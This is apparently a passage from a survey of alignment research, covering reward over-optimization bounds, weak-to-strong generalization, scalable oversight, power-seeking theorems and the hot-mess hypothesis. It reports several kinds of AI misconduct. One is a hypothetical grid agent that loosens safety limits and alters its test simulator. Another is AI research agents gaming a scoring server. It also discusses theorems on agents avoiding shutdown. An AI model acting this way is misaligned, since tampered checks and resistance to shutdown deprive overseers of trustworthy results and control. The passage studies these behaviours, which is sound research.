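The square-root bound also limits the range over which Gao and colleagues' formula can hold. It applies to losses as well as gains, so if the gold reward is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, its average can't fall more than √2·d below its starting value. The formula's βd² term eventually makes the predicted loss larger than this. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n formula violates the bound beyond about d = 12, a KL divergence of about 146. No one could sample enough answers to get there, but for such a reward the loss can't keep growing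 in proportion to d².

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared real methods with their exact limit on two tasks, summarizing posts and answering safely. Best-of-n came close to the limit at every KL divergence. Two common reinforcement-learning methods fell well short of it, even after a thorough search for good settings. This fits the earlier finding that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n. They measured the same reward they optimized, so the comparison tests efficiency and can't reveal over-optimization.

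Their theory covers imperfect rewards. Overrating an answer by X points makes it e^(X/λ) times too likely, so a 1-point error makes it 2.7 times too likely when λ is 1 and about 150 times too likely when λ is 0.2. They also prove that averaging many reward models removes the damage if their errors cancel out on average. Averaging would not remove faults that all the reward models share, such as a preference for confident answers inherited from the same human judges.

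### How much the preference data can support

The other half of the bound by Aouad and colleagues concerns data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and in their model nothing is known about the rest. For a given prompt, training can therefore do no better than pick the best of about 2pM relevant answers. The highest of N normally distributed rewards is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean.

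If there are 100,000 comparisons and 1% of answers are relevant to a prompt, the bound is 3.9 standard deviations, and raising the KL budget above 7.6 doesn't increase it. Ten times as many comparisons raise it to only 4.5. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the KL budget grow with log(pM), because a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one risks over-optimization. The bound levels off as the KL budget grows, which is consistent with the reward falling but doesn't imply that it will.

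They tested how the peak gold reward depends on the amount of data, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The number of comparisons, M, ranged from 600 to 300,000, and for each proxy they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this reward, compared with 80% for a line in √M and 57% for a line in M.

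However, a straight line in log M explained 99.0% of the variance, and the test could not distinguish it from the predicted form, a line in √(log M). Over this range √(log M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6, so its curve against log M is almost straight. The square root did fit better for the two larger proxies. The results are strong evidence that returns to preference data diminish roughly logarithmically, but weaker evidence for the exact exponent.

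It is also unclear what M stands for in the experiment. Each prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The gains may come from a wider variety of prompts rather than from more comparisons. The theorem also assumes that a comparison gives no information about other answers. But the experiment measured rewards on new prompts and new answers, where a proxy is useful only because it generalizes. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the shape of the curve than for the reasoning behind it.

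Making a third of the labels disagree with the gold model's ranking did not much change the shape of the curve. Human disagreement is harder to handle than this artificial noise, because people can share a bias that more comparisons reinforce. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

### A theorem about catastrophe

In the experiments, over-optimization reverses part of a gain. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask when it would leave people worse off than if they had never used the system. They study an agent that maximizes a fixed proxy reward based only on outcomes, which they call a consequentialist objective.

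Their definition of catastrophe uses two reference points. The first is the value of acting without any information, like a robot with an untrained network that falls over and lies there. This is useless but does little harm. The second is the value, to the designer, of a very capable agent pursuing a goal unrelated to the designer's. Such an agent might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable, so they assume this value is much lower. An outcome is catastrophic if its value falls below a chosen threshold between the two.

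Suppose an agent maintains a power grid's software, and its reward depends on keeping outages low and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns. A capable agent could loosen the safety limits that trigger them and alter the simulator so that the tests still pass, which would raise its reward and make a huge blackout more likely.

The main theorem gives a minimum for the information that the proxy reward must contain about the true one if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

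information ≥ (1/p) · D(v‖w)

Here p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. The threshold is v, and w is slightly above the value of pursuing an unrelated goal. D is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities v and w. The factor 1/p appears because a safe outcome is useful only if the agent can reach it, so the reward has to identify many alternatives.

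With v = 0.5, w = 0.01 and p = one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits. One comparison supplies at most one bit, so if comparisons are the only source of information, at least about 2.3 million are needed. With p = one in a billion, at least about 2.3 billion are needed.

The theorem holds under these conditions:

- The agent knows its environment and finds the behavior with the highest expected proxy reward.
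- The designer fixes the reward before the agent learns about the environment.
- The true values of different outcomes are independent, so knowing one reveals nothing about the others.
- What can be achieved is unrelated to what is desirable.

The independence condition is the furthest from practice, because reward models are useful for generalizing from one answer to similar ones. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share a value, and argue that 1/p would remain large because similar outcomes tend to be reachable in the same situations. But the groups still have to be independent of each other.

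Whether the required information is out of reach depends on p and w, which no one has measured. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome could take terabytes, and that a safe reward might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes. A bound that large requires w to be extremely small. The milder values above give a smaller bound. A reward model with 70 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each can hold about a trillion bits, and it starts with whatever information about human preferences is in its pretraining text. Having enough capacity doesn't make a reward safe, because the theorem gives a necessary condition for safety, not a sufficient one.

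Developers also rarely optimize a reward fully. They stop training early or add a KL penalty, and Marklund and colleagues prove that limits like these can help. However little information is available, some proxy reward, optimized to some limited degree, does better than acting without information, provided that some of the uninformed behaviors are better than others. This gain resembles the rising part of Gao and colleagues' curve. But the proof shows only that a suitable proxy exists, not that a developer's proxy is one.

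Marklund and colleagues state that their results apply to any objective produced by current industrial methods. That may be true, but most trained models don't maximize those objectives. Developers usually freeze a model's parameters before release, after which the model no longer explicitly optimizes the reward. Marklund and colleagues leave open when such a model is safe and what happens if the designer keeps updating the reward as the agent acts. Like other arguments about idealized agents, the theorem applies to a deployed model only if the model behaves as if it were maximizing a fixed goal.

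The true reward in this theorem is what the designer wants, so it accounts for the gap between people's labels and their intentions, which a gold model leaves out. But the theorem can't be used to calculate how large that gap is. Measuring it would take human judgments of answers from increasingly optimized models, including answers that look good at first but turn out to be wrong when checked carefully.

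## Weak supervisors training stronger models

Reward models learn from people's judgments, and people can judge only what they can check. Developers have mostly tested training on human feedback with answers that people understand, but they hope it will also work for systems that know more than their judges. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. People could not reliably judge whether such code is safe to run, so nobody knows what the assistant would learn from their ratings.

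A strong model trained on flawed ratings might learn to reproduce the raters' mistakes. The hope is that it already knows from pretraining what safe code looks like, and that even flawed ratings are enough for it to learn which of its abilities people want it to use.

### A small model in place of the human

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied the problem by using a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman system.

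1. Train the small model on correct labels for some task, then have it label new examples. Its answers are the weak labels.
2. Train a larger pretrained model, the student, on the weak labels. The student never sees a correct label.
3. Train a second copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its accuracy, called the strong ceiling, estimates what the larger model can do on the task.

The result is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

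PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 75%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 15/20, or 75%. A student that copied its supervisor exactly would score 60%, for a PGR of zero.

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and their pretraining compute varied by a factor of about ten million. The three kinds of task were answering 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, on topics such as ethics and common sense; finding the best move in chess puzzles; and reward modeling with human preference data collected for ChatGPT.

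| Task | PGR | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, over 40% across some small gaps | PGR falls |
| Reward modeling | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | Little change |

In experiments by Burns and colleagues, student models beat their weaker supervisors in nearly every setting. But the worst results were on reward modeling, which training on human feedback depends on. Burns and colleagues measured only how accurately the reward models predicted preferences, and did not train a language model against them. Such training can lower the true reward even when the reward model starts out fairly accurate.

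### Encouraging the student to disagree

Burns and colleagues got much better results on language questions when they added a loss term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers. In the version that the research group EleutherAI describes, the student trains toward a weighted average of the weak label and its own current answer, after that answer is rounded to yes or no. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 30% and the student gives it 80%. With equal weights, the target is (30% + 100%)/2, or 65%, so the student can still answer yes. Without the added term, the target would be 30%.

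With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%, but it made results slightly worse for smaller students. EleutherAI tried it with a supervisor of 0.5 billion parameters and a student of 8 billion. It helped on 16 of 21 datasets, which could be chance (p = 0.135 on one test and 0.079 on another). This is consistent with the results of Burns and colleagues, who also saw little effect at roughly those sizes.

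No single method worked on all three tasks. Training a series of models, each on labels from a slightly smaller one, helped on chess but made little difference on language questions and none on reward modeling. Training reward models first on the conversation text, without the human ratings, raised their performance gap recovered (PGR) by 10 to 20 points.

### Too many weak labels

Training rewards the student for copying its supervisor, so it is odd that the student does better. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, fitting the weak labels should lead to perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. They saw signs of this when the gap between student and supervisor was large: the student's true accuracy rose at first, then fell before the end of its first pass through the data. Stopping training at the best moment would have added about 5 points of PGR on reward modeling and 15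 on language questions, but identifying that moment requires correct labels.

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports the same pattern with much more data. Students larger than their teacher trained on 8 to 512 billion tokens of its output. Their loss fell below the teacher's, but with enough tokens it rose again to match the teacher's loss. A larger student can represent whatever function the teacher computes, so it will converge on that function if it sees enough of the teacher's answers. This explains why the student ends up matching the teacher, but not why it does better earlier in training. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies that question in linear regression and also emphasizes an intermediate number of weak labels.

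More encouragingly, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller students did, despite having more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller models, at least when the training data are limited.

### The misfit theorem

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions a student has to be at least as good as its supervisor. They measure errors as average squared differences, and call the trained student's remaining disagreement with the weak labels the misfit. Their theorem is

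student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

The student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the misfit, which is the disagreement between the two models. If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20.

The proof treats every function as a point, with the squared distance between two points defined as the average squared difference between their outputs. The functions the student can learn form a convex region, meaning one without dents or holes. Training takes the student to the point in this region closest to the supervisor. If the correct function is also in the region, the line from the student to the supervisor and the line from the student to the correct function meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from the supervisor to the correct function is then at least the sum of the squared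 distances from the student to each of them, and rearranging this inequality gives the theorem.

It needs four conditions:

- The outputs are numbers and the loss is squared error. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the result to the usual loss for classification.
- The region is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two learnable functions is also learnable. This holds if training adjusts only a final linear layer, but generally not if it adjusts the whole network. Mulgund and Pabbaraju allow for this by averaging k strong models, at the cost of an error term that shrinks as k grows.
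- The student finds the closest function for the whole population of examples. With n weak labels there is an extra error term that shrinks only as n^(−1/4), so making it ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many labels.
- The correct function is one the student can learn. If the best learnable function has an error of ε, the bound loosens by an amount proportional to √ε.

In experiments on predicting molecular properties, the gain followed the misfit closely but not exactly. For one property, Charikar and colleagues report results for eight supervisors of different sizes, and every student's error exceeded the simple bound by 0.04 to 0.17, as the extra error terms would allow. The supervisor with the lowest bound still produced the best student.

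The last condition is the main concern when the gap is wide. Charikar and colleagues expect ε to shrink as students become stronger, which would help. But a student flexible enough to represent the correct function may also be able to represent the supervisor's function, including its mistakes. If it can, its closest fit to the supervisor is the supervisor's own function, so the misfit is zero and the theorem, though still true, guarantees no improvement. The classical bounds similarly remained true but became useless for very large networks.

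If the student can't learn the correct function, it can end up worse than its supervisor. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives an example with three independent features, each equal to 1 or −1. The supervisor's labels depend on all three, but the student can use only two. It drops the third, so its misfit with the supervisor's labels is 1. If the supervisor was using the third feature correctly, dropping it raises the error from 3.25 to 4.25. If the supervisor had the feature's sign backward, dropping it lowers the error from 11.25 to 8.25. The inputs, weak labels and trained student are identical in both cases, so no amount of unlabeled data can distinguish them. Correct labels could, but people lack those when they supervise a system that knows more than they do.

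### Two differences from the real problem

Burns and colleagues name two differences between their setup and human supervision of a superhuman model, both of which probably make the results look too good.

The first difference is that language models learn to predict human writing, so a very capable one will have a detailed model of what people say and the mistakes they make. The easiest way to fit human ratings may then be to give the answer the rater would give. Today's student models had no comparable practice at predicting the small language models that supervised them, which may be why the larger students copied fewer errors. In the terms of the misfit theorem, human mistakes are more likely than a small model's to fall within what the student can learn.

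The other difference is pretraining leakage. The students were pretrained on a great deal of text by people who could do the tasks, including science questions much like those in the tests. The weak labels only had to draw out answers of a kind already in that text. No text contains superhuman answers, so a model would have to develop such knowledge some other way, and that knowledge may be harder to draw out.

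As a first check on leakage, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise newer networks that had learned from pictures without labels. These networks still did much better than AlexNet. So leakage isn't necessary for a gain, but the check doesn't show how much leakage contributed to the gain on language tasks.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) provides a more direct test, using human supervision on a task that pretrained models already do far better than people. The task is to guess a blogger's gender from the text of a post. Neither giving the models human labels as examples nor the standard training of commercial chatbots brought out their full ability. This is only one task, and an unusual one.

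The setup may also be too pessimistic in one respect, because the small model could only provide labels, whereas a person can question the strong model, look things up or ask another system for help.

### When the truth is not what stands out

The confidence term works only if the student's own predictions are worth reinforcing. Burns and colleagues expect this when the desired concept is salient, meaning that it stands out in the model's internal representation of the examples. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* illustrates the opposite case with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem is always the one that mentions the sun. A method that searches for the labels that are most consistent according to the model did no better than guessing, because the model does not associate mentioning the sun with a poem's quality.

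Methods meant to identify true statements can also pick up a different feature that stands out more. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that train on easy labeled questions or on no labels. Earlier tests had mostly used data in which no other feature stood out more than truth. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually accurate, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. Methods also did worse when some questions had no definite answer and when nearly all the training examples were of one kind, as in a search for rare malicious code among mostly harmless programs. No method handled any of these problems reliably, and combining methods helped only partly.

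These experiments used models with 8 and 70 billion parameters that had to answer without reasoning first, so the methods might do better with current models. The results still show that a method's success on standard datasets is weak evidence that it will work on questions whose answers nobody can check.

### Later tests and what PGR can hide

EleutherAI reproduced the basic effect, finding that student models outperformed their supervisors on all 21 datasets where there was room for improvement. The size of the effect varies a lot between tasks and pairs of models, and part of this variation comes from the metric.

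*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to supervise one with 70 billion. The performance gap recovered (PGR) was only 7% on the GSM8K math word problems and 36% on MATH, a harder set. A new training method raised both to over 120%. A PGR above 100% means that the student beat the copy trained on correct labels, which was meant to be the ceiling. On GSM8K, accuracy rose by 6.3 points, from 75.2% to 81.5%. These figures imply that the supervisor and the ceiling were only about 5.6 points apart, so one point of accuracy changes the PGR by about 18 points.

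Few later tests involve gaps between supervisor and student as wide as the largest in the original study, and those that varied the gap mostly found wider gaps harder to cross. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), a student with 7 billion parameters improved more under a supervisor of its own size than under one with 1.5 billion. *EnsemW2S* (2025) combined several weak models into a more accurate supervisor, but much larger students did not benefit when the supervisors were very small. Crossing the gap in steps, which had worked for chess, may help. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a method that discards weak labels it judges unreliable and then uses each trained student as the next teacher. This chain did better than crossing the gap in one step.

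Researchers have also used AI agents to search for better methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a supervisor with 0.5 billion parameters to train a student with 4 billion to predict which chat answers people prefer. Two researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents then worked for 800 hours in total and reached 0.97. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method also scored 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code.

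The agents could submit as many attempts as they liked to a server that held the correct labels and returned a PGR score. Supervisors of a superhuman model would have no such server. Some of the agents' attempts raised the score without using the weak supervisor at all. On mathematics, one agent told the student to choose the most common answer to each problem, which was usually right. Wen and colleagues caught and disqualified such entries, but only because they knew what the method was supposed to do. They also tried only one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger commercial model, and it gained 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They suspect that their simple way of reading the model's preferences was at fault.

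### Judges who know less than the model

In scalable oversight, developers try to help people give better labels instead of hoping that the student will correct for bad ones. A promising early result came from a 2022 study by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could talk to a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalyzed those data in *Confirmation bias* (2025) and found a less hopeful explanation. On factual exam questions, people who continued the conversation beyond one exchange were less likely to answer correctly. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, but the pattern fits a strategy in which people answer when they know and otherwise accept the model's answer without checking it. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of two-choice questions and guesses the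 rest, scoring 70%, and a model gets 75% of any group of them right. With this strategy, they together score 40% + 0.6 × 75%, or 85%. The advantage over the model alone comes entirely from answers the person knows and the model doesn't, so it disappears once the model knows them too.

Recchia and colleagues then tested people with little relevant knowledge. They gave 192 participants difficult questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time, and told them the model was usually but not always correct. Half read the model's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it. These arguments helped when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, participants researched the model's answers online, some with guidance from the model. With or without that guidance, they became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

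Confirmation bias is the tendency to favor information that supports what one already believes. A judge who knows that a model is usually right has good reason to believe it, and that reason gets stronger as the model improves. In a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues, summarized by Recchia and colleagues, experimenters assigned an AI adviser a right or wrong answer to argue for. Judges agreed more often with stronger advisers, which made the judges less accurate. This test is harsher than ordinary use because the assigned answer was wrong half the time.

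In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) fitted a model of the chance that a weaker AI system successfully oversees a stronger one, and found that it falls as the capability gap grows. Using AI judges that are nearly as capable as the model they check would keep the gap small, but such judges may share the model's blind spots.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance. Stronger models trained on a weaker supervisor's labels gained more on tasks where they differed more from the supervisor, but more capable models tended to make more similar mistakes. AI judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers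 correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, but on multiple-choice versions of the questions the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

A second judge helps less the more its mistakes overlap with the first judge's. If two judges each miss 10% of a model's errors independently, only 1% of the errors get past both. If they miss the same errors, 10% still get past both.

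## Whether more capable models fail more coherently

A second attempt by the same model can catch errors, much as a second judge can. If a model errs at random, a developer can ask it ten times and take the most common answer. Repetition doesn't help if the model gives the same wrong answer every time. And if the cause is a goal that nobody intended, every copy of the model will pursue that goal.

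Two opposing predictions describe how very capable systems will fail. One is that they will be coherent optimizers, whose behavior consistently serves a few goals, so their worst failures will come from having the wrong goals. The other is that behavior becomes less coherent as intelligence grows, so failures will look more like accidents.

### The argument from coherence

The first prediction draws on an old argument in decision theory, the money pump. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea, and will pay a cent for each swap it prefers. A trader can repeat these three swaps forever, each time leaving the agent with the drink it started with and three cents less. To avoid such losses, an agent has to rank its options consistently. Under further assumptions about how it handles risk, it has to act as if it were maximizing the expected value of a single score,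 its utility function.

People who expect capable systems to be coherent also argue that training and competition should tend to remove inconsistency because it is wasteful. But an inconsistent system loses money only if it encounters trades that exploit it. Any behavior can also be described as maximizing some utility function if the function may depend on everything the system has ever done, so calling a system a maximizer predicts nothing until someone specifies what its utility depends on.

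The danger comes from a second step, instrumental convergence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that almost any goal is easier to achieve if an agent stays in existence, keeps its goals unchanged and acquires resources. For example, an agent whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi can calculate more of them if nobody switches it off.

### What the power-seeking theorem proves

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) states part of this argument mathematically. The paper considers an agent that moves between a finite number of states and receives a fixed reward in each. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns at least as much total reward as any other.

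*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the idea with a simplified Pac-Man game that ends when a ghost kills Pac-Man or when he reaches a cherry or an apple. The rewards 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three endings in six ways. Death is the best ending in two of them, and a fruit is the best ending in the other four. Most of these reward functions favor staying alive because more of the endings leave Pac-Man alive, although none is defined in terms of survival.

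The general theorem works the same way. If one action leads to a set of possible futures that contains a copy of the futures after another action, then at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favor the first action as favor the second. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E is the average over possible reward functions. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state from which it can choose between two such states has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. With ten such states to choose from, the power would be 10/11.

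Such models usually represent shutdown as a single state that the agent cannot leave. Turner and colleagues proved that agents maximizing their average reward over unlimited time tend not to end up in any given state of this kind, and therefore tend to avoid shutdown. They conjecture, but have not proved, that optimal agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others.

Turner and colleagues' proof covers optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe. They also define "most" by counting every rearrangement of the rewards equally, whereas designers try to choose good ones. They acknowledge both limits and expect the main conclusions to carry over to less idealized agents.

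### From optimal policies to trained agents

Turner and Tadepalli removed the assumption of optimality. Their theorem requires only that the decision procedure be retargetable, meaning that changing its settings can redirect it from one outcome to others. If every setting that leads to death has n distinct variants that lead to survival, then at least n times as many settings lead to survival as to death. The theorem covers imperfect planners and even an agent that picks endings at random, but not an agent that takes the same action whatever its settings are.

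Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, counted only the goals that fit an agent's behavior in training, because a count over all possible settings doesn't describe what training produces. In the video game CoinRun, the coin is always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit the agent's behavior. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end.

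The agent might now face an unfamiliar situation where it can shut down or carry on, and where shutting down best serves its goal.

1. The agent can visit the shutdown state only once but can return to some other states repeatedly. For shutdown to be best, its reward must be higher than the reward of each of those states.
2. Swap the shutdown reward with the reward of one of those states. The agent can now collect the high reward again and again by staying on, so shutdown is no longer best.
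3. The new goal fits the training data as well as the old one did, because the swap affects only states that the agent never visited in training.
4. With n states to swap with, each goal that favors shutdown has n counterparts that favor avoiding it. At least n/(n + 1) of the goals therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

With nine such states the share is 90%, and with 99 it is 99%. Krakovna and Kramar turn this share into a probability by assuming that training gives the agent a goal picked at random from those that fit. They also assume a finite world, rewards that are never negative, an agent that cares enough about the distant future, and a new situation from which it can't reach any state it saw in training.

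Under the last condition, training provides no information about the choice, much as one hospital's scans provide none about a kind of patient it never sees. Language models differ because their training data include a lot of text about machines being switched off, and developers can train them on such cases directly. Such training may make them more or less willing to shut down, but either way it breaks the symmetry that the count depends on.

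### Useful power and catastrophic power

Philosophers have questioned how far such results support predictions of disaster. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow distinguishes the claim that power would be useful to have from the claim that pursuing it would be rational. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their goals, but few try to become one, because trying would take a lot of time and probably fail. An AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would lose time by stopping to acquire resources.

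Gallow grants, for the sake of argument, that an AI's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and finds that its choices would then be biased in three ways: toward leaving less to luck, toward keeping its desires unchanged, and toward having more choices later. Survival and resource acquisition aren't on the list, although either may coincide with having more choices in a particular case. The second bias is in dispute, since *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

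Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that a case for existential risk has to show that many AI systems would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Most people who want money wouldn't rob a bank, even if they were sure of getting away with it, because they also care about others and about the law. The theorem doesn't address how far an agent would go in pursuing power, since an agent with many options in the theorem's sense might use them to save whales.

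Thorstad also objects to the counting itself, using an example that replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there. Either developers can solve the shutdown problem by giving agents a Dreamland, which seems too easy, or a sensible agent would treat all those states as much the same. In the second case, we can't infer much about what the agent would do from the number of states on each side.

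This seems right as a criticism of using the count as a probability. The count depends on how a modeler divides the world into states, just as the double-descent peak in decision trees depended on how researchers counted complexity. The theorem remains true, but a forecast based on it also needs evidence about which goals training produces. Thorstad doubts that training will produce catastrophic goals, partly because language models understand instructions well. When asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up cancer research, GPT-4o said it would not and gave moral reasons. But a model's description of what it would do is weak evidence about its behavior, and a system can understand what people want without being motivated by it.

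*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) points out that an agent's options often have no clear ranking by power, so convergence predicts little. It argues that convergence predicts more if agents have a chance to gain absolute or nearly absolute power.

### The hot-mess hypothesis

In 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the hot mess theory, which holds that more intelligent entities behave less coherently. A "hot mess" undermines its own efforts, and its behavior doesn't fit any single goal. On this view, a very capable AI might cause great harm, but more through disorder, as a badly run factory does, than by carrying out a plan.

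His evidence was a small survey, described in *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026). Four people listed 60 entities, including animals, famous people, organizations and AI models. Without knowing the hypothesis, five people ranked the entities by intelligence and six others ranked them by coherence. In each category, entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

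The raters mostly agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence. The question also combined two ideas: how well a single fixed goal explains an entity's behavior, and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. A single goal explains a thermostat's behavior very well. A large company has many goals, which makes its behavior harder to explain this way, but it isn't necessarily worse at achieving them.

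### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues, a group that includes Sohl-Dickstein, looked for a measure that didn't depend on opinion. They gave a model the same task many times and split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance measures how much individual answers scatter around that average. In textbooks, the scatter usually comes from retraining a model on different samples. Here the model stays fixed, and the scatter comes from randomness in generating answers and, on exam questions, from changing the worked examples in the prompt. The researchers define incoherence as variance divided by error, so 0% means the model errs the same way every time.

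For exam questions, the main version uses KL divergence. A version based on the Brier score gave similar results and is easier to work out by hand. The table applies the Brier version to one question with four options, assuming the model picks a single option each time.

| Answers over many attempts | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same wrong option | 2.00 | 0 | 0% |
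| A random guess each time | 0.75 | 0.75 | 50% |
| Right 60% of the time, otherwise always the same wrong option | 0.32 | 0.48 | 60% |
| Right 90% of the time, otherwise always the same wrong option | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

The last model is by far the best and also the most "incoherent". If a model gives the same wrong answer every time it gets a question wrong, its incoherence on that question equals the fraction of its answers that are right.

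The same thing can happen when models improve across a whole test. Suppose bias² falls from 0.20 to 0.02 and variance falls from 0.10 to 0.03. Total error drops from 0.30 to 0.05, but incoherence rises from 33% to 60%. The model has not become more erratic, since its variance fell by more than two-thirds. Someone worried about consistent pursuit of a wrong goal should welcome this change, because systematic error fell to a tenth of what it was.

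### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

The tests covered Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were current in mid-2025. The models answered graduate-level science questions from GPQA, exam questions from MMLU, and questions about their own attitudes to matters such as being switched off. They also tried to fix real software problems from SWE-bench. Each model made at least 30 attempts at each task.

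On every kind of task, incoherence was higher when models reasoned longer or took more actions. Difficulty could explain this pattern, because models write more on harder questions. Some critics also said the finding is trivial, because anyone makes more random mistakes on harder tasks.

A rise in incoherence on harder coding tasks doesn't follow automatically from lower pass rates. The researchers scored each of a program's tests as passed or failed, so the incoherence of a single test equals its pass rate. If harder tasks simply lowered every pass rate, incoherence would fall. For it to rise, more of the error has to come from tests that a model passes only some of the time, and less from tests that it always fails.

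Hägele and colleagues also controlled for difficulty by comparing attempts at the same question. They split the attempts by whether they used more or less reasoning than the median for that question, and split coding attempts by number of actions. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but incoherence was considerably higher in the longer half, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation.

This comparison still doesn't show that long reasoning makes models inconsistent. On some questions, short arguments may support only one or two of the options, while longer arguments can support any of them. The inconsistency would then come from the question rather than the model. A model may also write more because it is already uncertain which answer to give.

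When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy rose, and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. This is some evidence that long reasoning doesn't itself cause incoherence, because if it did, a larger budget should have increased incoherence. Unusually long reasoning looks more like a symptom of uncertainty, so it could be a useful warning sign for people who monitor models.

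Averaging several attempts had a much larger effect. With o4-mini on GPQA, averaging E answers divided the variance by about E and left the bias unchanged, as theory predicts. In the earlier example, with bias² of 0.02 and variance of 0.03, averaging ten answers would reduce incoherence from 60% to 13%. Developers can do this for an exam question, but not for an agent whose actions can't be undone.

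### Model size and difficulty

The hot-mess hypothesis is about intelligence, so varying model size tests it more directly than varying reasoning length. Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model (32 billion parameters) reasoned about them. Larger models were less incoherent on the easiest questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Bias fell with size at a similar rate in all groups, while variance fell much more slowly on hard questions.

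On the hardest MMLU questions, incoherence also tended to rise with size in the Gemma 3 family but not in Llama 3. Critics pointed out that for Gemma 3, incoherence fell with size on four of the five question groups. In a revised summary, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and incoherence "inconsistent", which fits the data better than the survey's simple trend. Scale doesn't reliably make errors either more systematic or more random.

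### Small transformers that imitate an optimizer

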